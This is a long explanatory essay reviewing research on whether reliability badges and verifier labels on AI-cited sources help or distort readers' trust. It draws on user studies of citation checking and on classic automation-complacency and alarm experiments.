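# Do Machine-Generated Reliability Badges Calibrate or Distort Human Trust?

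## What is a reliability badge, and what would it mean for one to calibrate trust?

A reliability badge is a visible label, colour, score or icon that a machine assigns to a claim or citation to show how far a reader should trust it. Such badges now appear in some AI systems that answer questions and link to sources. The links are a known weak point because some lead nowhere and others lead to a real document that does not support the sentence citing it. One remedy is to run a second automated check on every citation and show the reader the result. The reader may then go straight to the doubtful links, or may see a row of ticks and open none of them.

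Suppose someone asks an AI system whether cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes city streets safer. The answer contains three claims, each with a link to its source: injuries in one city fell by 20% in the two years after the change (the city's transport report), a review of forty such schemes found the same effect on average (a journal article), and bus journeys took about a minute longer (a newspaper story). The first two links have green ticks beside them, and the third has an amber triangle. The tick is a pass badge, which marks a citation that the machine has checked and found to support its claim. The triangle is a warning flag, which marks a citation that looks doubtful.

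Two of these three badges are wrong. The journal review measured driving speeds, not injuries, so its tick is a false pass. The newspaper story does give the figure for buses, further down the page, so its triangle is a false flag. This example was invented to show both kinds of error in one answer. How often real systems make these errors has to be measured.

### From an answer to a badge

The system that assigns the badges, called a verifier, is often a language model itself. It first splits the answer into claims. The sentence about the journal article contains two, that the review covered forty schemes and that it found a similar fall in injuries. A verifier that treats them as one must give a single verdict on something half right. Next it fetches as much of the cited document as it can reach. In the example, the newspaper has a paywall, so the verifier gets only the opening paragraphs.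 Then it compares each claim with the text it has. The review is about 30 km/h limits, covers forty schemes and reports a fall of about a fifth, but in speeds rather than injuries. A comparison that relies on resemblance will still rate the match highly.

The comparison produces a verdict, often a score. Suppose the transport report scores 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the review 0.74 and the newspaper 0.40. The developer has to choose the lowest score that earns a tick. A threshold of 0.7 gives the review a tick. Raising it to 0.8 would correctly give the review a triangle instead, but would also give one to every sound citation scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. The same verifier can therefore produce more or fewer ticks depending on the threshold, and a developer who reduces false passes usually gets more false flags. Finally, the system displays the result, and may attach a mark to each link,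 colour each sentence, or give one label to the whole answer.

*Answer verification*, documentation from the small legal-AI vendor Vaquill, describes a working pipeline of this kind. Direct quotations must appear word for word in the source, and citations of cases and statutes must resolve to a real authority. A paraphrase must match the meaning of the source passage, and the cited material must support the reasoning behind an inference. A claim that passes all four checks, which presumably means all that apply to that type of claim, is labeled "Verified". A claim that passes only some is "Partially Verified", and the system flags or removes claims that fail before the answer reaches the reader. The documentation gives no error rate for any of the checks.

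Vaquill gives each response a single badge, and one unsupported material claim makes the whole response "Unverified", whether it contains two claims or thirty. The reader has to look inside the response to see how much of it failed, what failed, and why.

### Four things a tick could mean

A tick beside a citation might mean that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that it is dependable, or that the claim is true. The transport report in the example exists, and it supports the claim because it contains a table showing a 20% fall in injuries. But it is not a dependable source on this question, because the office that ran the scheme wrote it and measured the fall from a year with unusually many crashes. If a later count over a longer period showed an 8% fall, the claim would also be false, but a tick that meant only that the source supports the claim would still be correct.

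Products now on the market test different items on this list, and existence is the easiest to test. In May 2026 the legal publisher LexisNexis launched Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, which check the citations in a draft written by a lawyer or an AI system and flag any that cannot be confirmed in the company's own sources. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills, Collaboration Workrooms* (2026) quoted the company's promise that the "cited authority exists and is retrievable" and inferred from this wording that the tool could not confirm that a case supports the proposition a lawyer cites it for. Citations that lack this support are common in the court cases about AI-invented law.

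LexisNexis has since promised more. By late November, its *Trusted Content* described Shepard's Verify as also "flagging unsupported statements", but did not define "unsupported". Its *Lexis+ with Protégé* offered to verify citations for "validation, status, and treatment", the last two of which concern how later courts have dealt with a case. A lawyer who learned in May what the absence of a flag meant could easily be wrong about it six months later.

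With its "Verified" badge, Vaquill claims only that the cited source supports the statement. The badge does not certify that the source is current, controlling or applicable to the reader's facts, and Vaquill advises lawyers to check critical authorities themselves before filing.

Labels about a source's standing differ in what they indicate. LexisNexis (2025) added an orange "At Risk" indicator to its AI assistant for cases whose authority may be in doubt. In *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* (May 2026), Google announced that it was extending its "Highly Cited" badge to more of the articles in its search results and bringing "Preferred" labels into its AI answers. "Highly Cited" marks an article that many other stories have cited, and "Preferred" marks a site that the user has chosen. Sources with either label may tend to be reliable, but a widely cited story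 can still be wrong, and users can choose unreliable sites.

The research tool scite sorts the passages in which one paper cites another into "supporting", "contrasting" and "mentioning". The University of Calgary (2025) described the tool for researchers and warned that its classifications are sometimes inaccurate. The "supporting" label can also mislead, because it describes how a citing paper treats the paper it cites. It doesn't guarantee that the cited paper supports the sentence for which a reader or an AI system cites it.

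Truth is the hardest thing for a badge to test, and the best-known attempt tested only for agreement with something on the web. In 2024, Google's help page *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button that ran a Google search on the statements in an answer from Gemini, the company's AI assistant. Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. No colour meant that there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or that it was not meant as a factual one. If a dozen news sites had repeated the city's 20%, that sentence would have turned green. Green also did not assess Gemini's citations, because the link shown was not necessarily one that Gemini had used in writing the answer. Orange was less useful as guidance, because readers should respond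 differently when sources disagree with a statement than when the search finds nothing relevant. By October 2026 Google had retitled the page *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, and it described a button that lists sources, with no mention of double-checking or its colours.

All of these labels differ from an AI system's confidence in its own answer. A confidence cue, such as "I am fairly sure" or 85% printed beside a sentence, requires no document, whereas a verifier's badge reports a comparison between a claim and a text. A system may express certainty about a true statement but link to an irrelevant source, or hedge about a figure that the cited report states outright. In practice, confidence cues and badges are easily confused. When a reader hovers over a sentence, Vaquill's display shows which source supports it and "at what confidence level", and many people will read this score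 for the comparison as a score for the claim itself. Readers also differ considerably in how they interpret such numbers. The separation between answering and verifying also depends on the system's design. If one language model writes the answer and then checks it in a separate step, it may miss the same errors both times.

### Trust, reliance and the fit between trust and reality

Research on automation treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an automated system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or using what the system produces. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, a reader may distrust an AI answer and still paste it into a memo because the deadline is in ten minutes.

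Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual reliability of the thing trusted. In *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) use the definition from John Lee and Katrina See, whose model of trust in automation is the most cited in the field. They define calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement, meaning how closely a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches how trustworthy it is. Measuring this requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, a point Rehman (2026) makes in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* when discussing the limits of the paper's own survey. In that survey, 342 AI users in South Korea rated a system of their choice. Those who trusted their system more also tended to say that their trust matched its performance, but people who trusted a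 bad system far too much would presumably have said the same.

Miscalibrated trust can lead to over-reliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, or under-reliance, which is rejecting right ones. Some of the literature calls these misuse and disuse. More trust is not in itself a good result, because it can reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for 100 citations, of which 80 support their claims and the other 20 do not. It compares a reader without badges, who accepts 60% of each kind, with three other readers.

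| Effect of the badges | Supported citations accepted (of 80) | Unsupported citations accepted (of 20) | Wrong decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badges | 48 | 12 | 44 |
| Reader accepts more of everything | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| Reader accepts less of everything | 32 | 8 | 56 |
| Reader tells the two kinds apart better | 56 | 4 | 28 |

The reader who accepts more of everything makes fewer mistakes than before, 32 instead of 44, but has learned nothing about which citations are bad. Errors fall only because most of the citations were sound. Had 80 of the 100 been unsupported, the same rise in acceptance would have increased the errors from 56 to 68. Even when most citations are sound, this reader accepts 16 unsupported ones where the unaided reader accepted 12, and in a court filing those four may matter more than all the needless doubts combined. A reader who accepts less of everything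 avoids four bad citations but rejects 16 more good ones.

Only the last row shows calibration. There, the reader accepts 70% of the supported citations and 20% of the unsupported ones. The total is 60, the same as with no badges, so a questionnaire about trust in the system might show no change.

A badge also adds a second thing to trust. The reader must now judge both the citations and the verifier, and can be wrong about either. Lucas and colleagues say that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they have seen it work, and point to the many users who trusted ChatGPT's output before its invented references came to light. A visible error ends that blind faith, though good performance can restore some trust. On this account, readers will trust a new badge too much at first, and one plainly wrong tick may then lower their trust more than an error rate of one in a hundred justifies.

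Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its error rate warrants. Suppose a reader stops opening ticked links because the last fifty ticks were all sound. That reader is complacent if the verifier wrongly passes one citation in ten, but not if it wrongly passes one in a million. Automation bias is following an automated aid instead of looking for or weighing other evidence. An extreme case would be a reader who opens the journal review, sees that it is all about driving speeds, and still accepts the sentence about injuries because of the tick. Something like this seems to happen with AI advice. Rehman cites experimental evidence that people frequently follow it against other available information or their own judgement.

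### Redirecting effort or replacing it

Companies that ship these badges tend to promise both that users will have less to check and that they will know where to check. Vaquill offers its checks "instead of you having to cite-check every paragraph" and says the system shows the user where to double-check. *Google Gemini*, a short Microsoft design note on the double-check button, praises the button because it "eases the burden of verification on users" and says it might reduce over-reliance. The note also cautions that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users.

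The two promises correspond to two hypotheses about readers. The redirection hypothesis is that readers open flagged links more often and ticked links less often, and so catch more bad citations with the same effort. The replacement hypothesis is that readers rely on the badge instead of checking. They accept ticked citations, reject flagged ones, and open few links. In a worse version, knowing that a checking step exists reassures them even about the flagged citations.

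Only wrong badges can separate the hypotheses by their outcomes, because a reader who looks and a reader who obeys make the same decisions when the badges are correct. A false flag separates them better than a false pass. A reader who treats the amber triangle as a reason to look will open the newspaper story, find the minute's delay and keep the claim, while a reader who treats it as a verdict will discard the claim. Both readers may well miss the false pass on the journal review, because redirection also takes attention away from ticked links.

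When readers obey badges instead of checking citations, the harm depends on how much they checked before. Suppose a verifier flags 14 of the 20 unsupported citations in the earlier example of 100, along with 6 sound ones, and assume, generously, that anyone who opens a link judges it correctly. A reader without badges who opens 20 links at random will find about 4 unsupported citations. A reader who opens the 20 flagged links instead will find 14 and clear the 6 sound ones. A reader who opens nothing and rejects whatever is flagged also avoids those 14, but loses the 6 sound ones. Both readers who use the badges still accept the 6 unsupported citations the verifier missed. Obeying the badges therefore raises the number of unsupported citations accepted from 0 to 6 for a lawyer who used to open all 100 links, and lowers it from 20 to 6 for someone who used to open none and believe everything.

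## How often do readers check the citations in AI answers?

In experiments that recorded what people did, readers looked at the citations in roughly a tenth to a quarter of the AI answers that had any. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website that returned answers of up to three sentences. Some participants got answers with one or five citations, shown as small numerals. They moved the mouse over a numeral in 193 of 1,976 such answers, or 9.8%. Hovering showed just the web address, so even this low figure measures only how often people looked at a link.

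Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, watched 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. No chatbot reached 25% on either measure. The sample was very small, but the researchers had asked the students to judge the accuracy of each answer, which should have encouraged checking.

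Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and let them use a fictional AI system called Theta. Four of Theta's responses came with three links each. Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of those responses, but 189 people never opened any and 45 opened at least one every time. A reliability badge could have replaced link-checking only among the 119 who opened any links, especially those 45.

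Counting clicks on citations misses the checking that people do elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some participants checked regardless of the question and others never did. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of the pages participants opened were links that the chatbot had supplied. A web-search button below the chatbot must have drawn some people away from the links. Still, a badge beside a citation would have marked links that these participants rarely opened.

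Readers can also question the chatbot itself, though this is a weak check because the same system answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in a large collection of real conversations. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. This is not a rate for all answers, since it excludes users who read an answer and did not reply. Few of these users had a link to open, as only 1.3% of the answers contained a written web address, while about 32% contained language appealing to research, experts or some other authority. The records do not show whether anyone clicked.

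### What people say they do

Self-reported checking rates are higher. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a verification rate of 86.7%, based on valid survey responses from 94 researchers about their citation habits. Yet 41.5% of the researchers also admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

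Embarrassment probably explains part of the gap between these answers and the observed rates. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence, and researchers have a reason not to admit to unread citations. People can also mean different things by "verifying". Someone may look up every paper that a chatbot suggests and still copy the entries for familiar papers straight from Google Scholar, so the 86.7% and 41.5% figures do not strictly contradict each other. Some may also count merely confirming that a title exists as verifying.

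People may check more when someone is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, about two and a half times the rate in the online experiment. The researchers had also asked them not to search the web, so the links were their main way to check anything outside the chatbot.

A scientist whose name is on a paper also has more to lose from a bad reference than a volunteer paid two dollars to rate ten answers. Professionals could therefore check citations much more often than the participants in these experiments did, though the survey is weak evidence of how much more often.

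### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues interpret the low rate of checking they found using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, drops off the car and goes home instead of staying to watch. If the same is true of AI answers, citations should raise trust by making monitoring possible, whether or not readers check them, and the readers who do check should be those who trust the answer less.

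The results were consistent with both predictions. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average trust rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but this correlation doesn't establish whether checking lowered their trust or they checked answers they already doubted. Ratings of later answers did not fall after a check, even when the citation was irrelevant, so checking did little to change participants' view of the chatbot.

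However, people who don't check an answer's citations don't necessarily trust the answer. Some are busy, already know the answer, or don't much care. Participants in this experiment chose their own questions and gained nothing from a correct answer, so the 90% of answers that went unchecked must include many that participants didn't feel strongly about.

The experiment's best-known claim is that citations raised trust even when they were random. For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the links with ones drawn from other people's questions. In their statistical model, a citation added 0.39 points to the rating, but 0.27 of that was lost if the citation was random. Answers with random citations therefore rated about 0.13 points above answers with none, a difference that could easily be chance given how widely the ratings varied. The only direct comparison covers random citations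 that participants had hovered over. Those answers scored slightly lower than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73), which could also be chance.

The 0.27-point penalty is puzzling. Readers who did not hover over a citation saw the same numerals in both conditions, so they could not have known that a link was irrelevant. Participants checked too few answers to account for so large a difference across all answers. Much of the difference probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis understates this chance variation because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent. The comparison between answers with and without citations has the same weakness.

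### Valid and broken references

A much larger experiment gives firmer evidence that references reassure people who do not examine them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Every group saw the same text, taken from Google's AI-generated search summaries, but presented differently. One group saw plain AI answers, and another saw them with clickable references. Other groups saw coloured highlighting, a rating supposedly from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. A final group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it.

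After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings to measure trust. They asked separately whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects are small, but both passed a test that reshuffled the assignment of participants to groups. References had larger effects on people without a college degree than on those with one, and larger effects on Democrats than on Republicans.

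Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the references mattered by replacing one link in some of the answers. The new link was broken for five queries and led to irrelevant content for two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and willingness to share did not change measurably either. Participants given references spent longest on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there had no detectable effect on their trust in that answer or in later ones.

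This result shows that ratings of an answer are almost no guide to whether its links are sound. It does not quite show that people trusted something false, because only one reference in each altered answer was bad and the text stayed the same. A reader who found the broken link could reasonably still believe the answer.

One of the two remaining queries, about government policy to fight inflation, is more troubling. Google's system had recommended more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and had cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because its reference was already faulty. But they kept it in the comparison between answers with and without references, and the query was one of only three out of nine where adding references clearly raised both trust and willingness to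 share.

### Green and orange highlighting

Li and Aral describe their coloured highlighting as a display of the AI system's confidence in its own conclusions, but participants saw something closer to a verifier's badge. The researchers told them that the colours showed the result of a web search on each statement, which is how Google once explained the colours of Gemini's double-check button. Li and Aral applied the colours by hand, green to statements with valid references and orange to claims that they had found disputed online.

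Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. According to the paper's abstract, this happened whether the confidence shown was high or low, but every highlighted answer had either both green and orange or only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, so the orange-only answers probably account for most of the overall fall. It remains unknown whether green highlighting alone would raise trust.

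The experiment also cannot show whether the drop in trust was warranted, because participants rated each answer as a whole. The colours helped readers if they became warier of the orange statements in particular, but only made them more suspicious if they became warier of the whole answer. The ratings would look the same in both cases.

Compared with plain AI answers, highlighting reduced clicks by 0.4 per page and time by about 5 seconds, while references added 0.3 clicks and about 6 seconds. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales. If all the extra clicks in the reference group went to references, participants opened about one link for every three answers. Li and Aral had removed the references from the highlighted answers, so the fall in clicks there cannot mean that people opened fewer sources. Clicks fell by about as much in the groups that saw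 user ratings or an explanation of AI search.

Highlighting shortened the time people spent, and orange alone shortened it further. User ratings and explanations did not clearly shorten it. Readers may have treated orange as a reason to dismiss an answer quickly. The page had no links, so they also had little else to do with the warning.

### When sources reduce errors

Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, which seems to conflict with the finding that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. Their experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

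| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as would happen if readers became more accepting of any answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

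The difference between attitudes and decisions explains most of the conflict with Li and Aral. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified that answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but agreement with the wrong answers fell by ten percentage points. Li and Aral measured only attitudes, since their participants rated answers and had no decision to get right.

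The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment also differed in that they all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding out when Theta was wrong. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. By these figures, the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link accounted for a little over half of the total improvement from having sources. However, participants chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful.

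Among those who opened a source, 63% still ended up with the wrong answer. Even when a badge directs readers to the right link, they have to find the answer on the page. The page may not state it plainly, and a hurried reader can miss it when it does. The earlier calculation about readers who open only the flagged links was based on the assumption that they judge every opened link correctly. These results suggest that real readers would gain much less.

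Participants did better with errors they could see without leaving the page. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with Theta in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was wrong but consistent. Because there were only three self-contradictory explanations, some other feature of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

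Kim and colleagues presume that broken or irrelevant links would not have helped participants in this way, and warn that such links might even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Their experiment did not test this, because it included no bad links.

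## What does research on alarms and automated aids show about people who monitor machines?

A reader who sees a verifier's badges is in much the same position as a pilot with an automated warning system. In both cases, a machine monitors something for a person and is usually right, but the person has to deal with its errors. Psychologists were studying this arrangement, mostly in flight simulators, long before language models existed. Their experiments used an automated checker whose errors they controlled, which most studies of citations lack.

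### Missing what the aid misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the classic demonstration of automation complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks while an automated aid monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the aid normally turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the aid missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, in effect a false pass, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

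Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group of participants, the aid caught 14 of them in every block (87.5%), and for another it caught nine (56.25%). For a third group, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the aid was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Participants with the alternating aid soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with a constant aid caught far fewer, and the gap grew with time. When the researchers switched the aid off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to a constant aid improved but never caught up with the other group.

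More surprisingly, when an aid's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how attentive people were. People whose aid missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as those whose aid missed two, although the study had so few participants at each level that it could have failed to detect a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of an aid that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. If so, a verifier with a steady error rate could make readers complacent even if that rate is high.

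When watching the gauges was their only task, however, participants in the 1993 paper caught the aid's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A paralegal who spends an afternoon only checking citations may therefore resist complacency better than one who is also trying to finish a memo.

People can also do the wrong thing because an aid tells them to. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguished these errors of commission from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the aid did not mention. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events in a simulated flight, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and named the button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on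 six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They could have avoided all these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

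On average, these students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. On a questionnaire they would have appeared too distrustful of the aid, but their behaviour shows that they relied on it too much.

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. The NASA report supports this for the six unannounced events, but not overall. Across all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses and those without it gave 83.7, because the aid's help with the other events outweighed the errors it caused. A badge could likewise reduce a reader's total errors while causing some the reader would not have made without it.

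### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed two decades of such experiments and argued that complacency and automation bias largely share a cause, which is how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay more attention to those that only a person can do and less to the one that a machine seems to be handling. As hours pass without a problem, it becomes easier to check the machine less often. On this account, people can neglect an aid even if they don't trust it much, because another task is more urgent.

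Eye-tracking studies support the attention account. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite several in which operators who missed an aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. When two other teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, complacency persisted. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who looked at the right information and still followed the wrong advice, apparently because they did not take in what they saw. Similarly, a reader might skim the source behind a ticked claim and accept the claim without taking in what the source says.

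Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They reported that practice alone did not remove complacency and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Working in pairs did not prevent it either.

A second experiment in Skitka's report largely agrees, except that training reduced one kind of error. The 144 students worked alone or in two-person crews, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group also heard about the two kinds of error that people tend to make with such aids. This last group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Training did not affect how many unannounced events students missed, and having a second crew member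 did not reduce either kind of error.

Showing half the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid had no effect. Many AI products display a similar permanent reminder to check important information. Warning flags differ from these prompts because they identify which items most need checking, so the failure of "Verify" does not show that flags would fail too.

### Responding to an alarm and relaxing in silence

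An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it does not. Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called these effects compliance and reliance. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting when the light comes on, and relies on the system by no longer worrying about ice while the light is off. Because "reliance" usually means acting on any of a system's outputs, this narrower kind can be called relaxing in silence.

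With citations, complying means treating a flagged link as doubtful, and relaxing in silence means leaving a ticked link unopened. The first should depend on how many flags are false, and the second on how many ticks are false. Readers who have met many false flags but no false ticks ought to become sceptical of flags and still trust ticks.

The analogy with alarms is inexact because a tick appears beside every citation that passes and looks like an endorsement, whereas an alarm's silence is easy to forget. Parasuraman's green light is closer to a tick in this respect. A system that flags only doubtful citations is closer to an ordinary alarm. The alarm research does not settle which design makes readers relax more.

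People do not keep the two behaviours as separate as the theory suggests. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a target with a joystick while deciding whether a gauge had gone out of range. Checking the aid took effort because reading the gauge required some mental arithmetic. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The last two aids were each right in 60% of trials, and participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The table shows how often participants' judgements matched the aid's.

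| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Silence, no fault | Silence, fault missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | none occurred | 93% | none occurred |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | none occurred |
| Prone to misses | 100% | none occurred | 82% | 5% |

Students whose aid often missed faults stopped assuming that its silence meant nothing was wrong. They reported 95% of the faults it missed, but they also reported a fault in 18% of the trials where it was correctly silent. If readers discovered that a verifier let through many bad citations, they might start to find fault with good ones too.

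False alarms impaired performance more broadly than misses did. Students whose aid gave false alarms rejected about two-thirds of them and still accepted 93% of the true alarms, so they were evidently checking the gauge instead of obeying or ignoring every alarm. But they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent. Their aid never missed a fault, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during those periods, but the false alarms had apparently made them doubt the aid in general. They also distinguished faults from normal readings less accurately than the students with the miss-prone aid.

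However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, found that alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concluded that systems prone to misses appear to do more harm to performance. The disagreement may come from differences in how often the alarms were wrong and how much work it took to check them. Dixon and colleagues also used small groups of eight students or fewer. These studies don't justify a rule that developers should always prefer false passes to false flags, or the reverse. A narrower and more useful result is that a false flag can reduce the attention people give to citations that the verifier has correctly passed.

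### The 70% estimate

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, compared people's performance with and without an automated aid across many experiments, and plotted the difference against the percentage of cases the aid got right. When the aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people did worse with it than without it. That figure is often quoted as the minimum reliability for a useful aid.

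Others have since turned this average into a rule. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite it as a finding that automation less than 70% reliable is "worse than useless", and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, call 70–75% a critical threshold. When the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted a standard for software that predicts when two aircraft will fly too close together, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) examined where the figure came from in *Separation Management*. They count sixteen studies that met Wickens and Dixon's criteria. In each, participants could see all the raw data that the aid used, and they had either experienced the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it made some.

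Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more rigorous method and 12 studies, and estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The interval extends below 50%, so an aid that is wrong more often than right might still help. They also looked for a minimum share of alerts that must be genuine, which would be more useful to designers of warning flags, but found no reliable relationship between people's performance and that share, the hit rate, or the false alarm rate.

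An aid's percentage of correct answers also depends on how many easy cases are counted. The aircraft software scored well over 65% when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, but below 39% when they didn't. The same problem affects citation verifiers. If 95 of every 100 citations are sound, a verifier that ticks every citation is 95% reliable but catches none of the bad ones.

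The comparison with unaided people also differs for citations. Participants in the experiments behind the estimate were there to do the task and did it reasonably well without help. Some readers of AI answers open every link, but many open none, so no single threshold can suit all of them.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Likelihood alarms, which signal how probable a problem is instead of only whether there is one, are a precedent for badges with several colours or a score. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants steered with a joystick while judging sets of numbers for signs of a problem, and an alarm used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a problem was. The researchers found that such alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without adding to their mental load.

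The best evidence for citation badges is probably a later experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. They compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary on-off alarm, and let some participants check alarms against the underlying data. Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with it more often and did better on both of their tasks. Being able to check improved their decisions about both types of alarm. Checking made them worse at the other task when they used the on-off alarm but not when they used the likelihood alarm, presumably because they could save their checking for the alarms that were in real doubt, as a designer of badges would hope.

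Pilots have also benefited from seeing an aid's confidence level. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an aid that detects ice on an aircraft and recommends a response. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require opposite responses, so wrong advice is dangerous. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level, which changed with conditions. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

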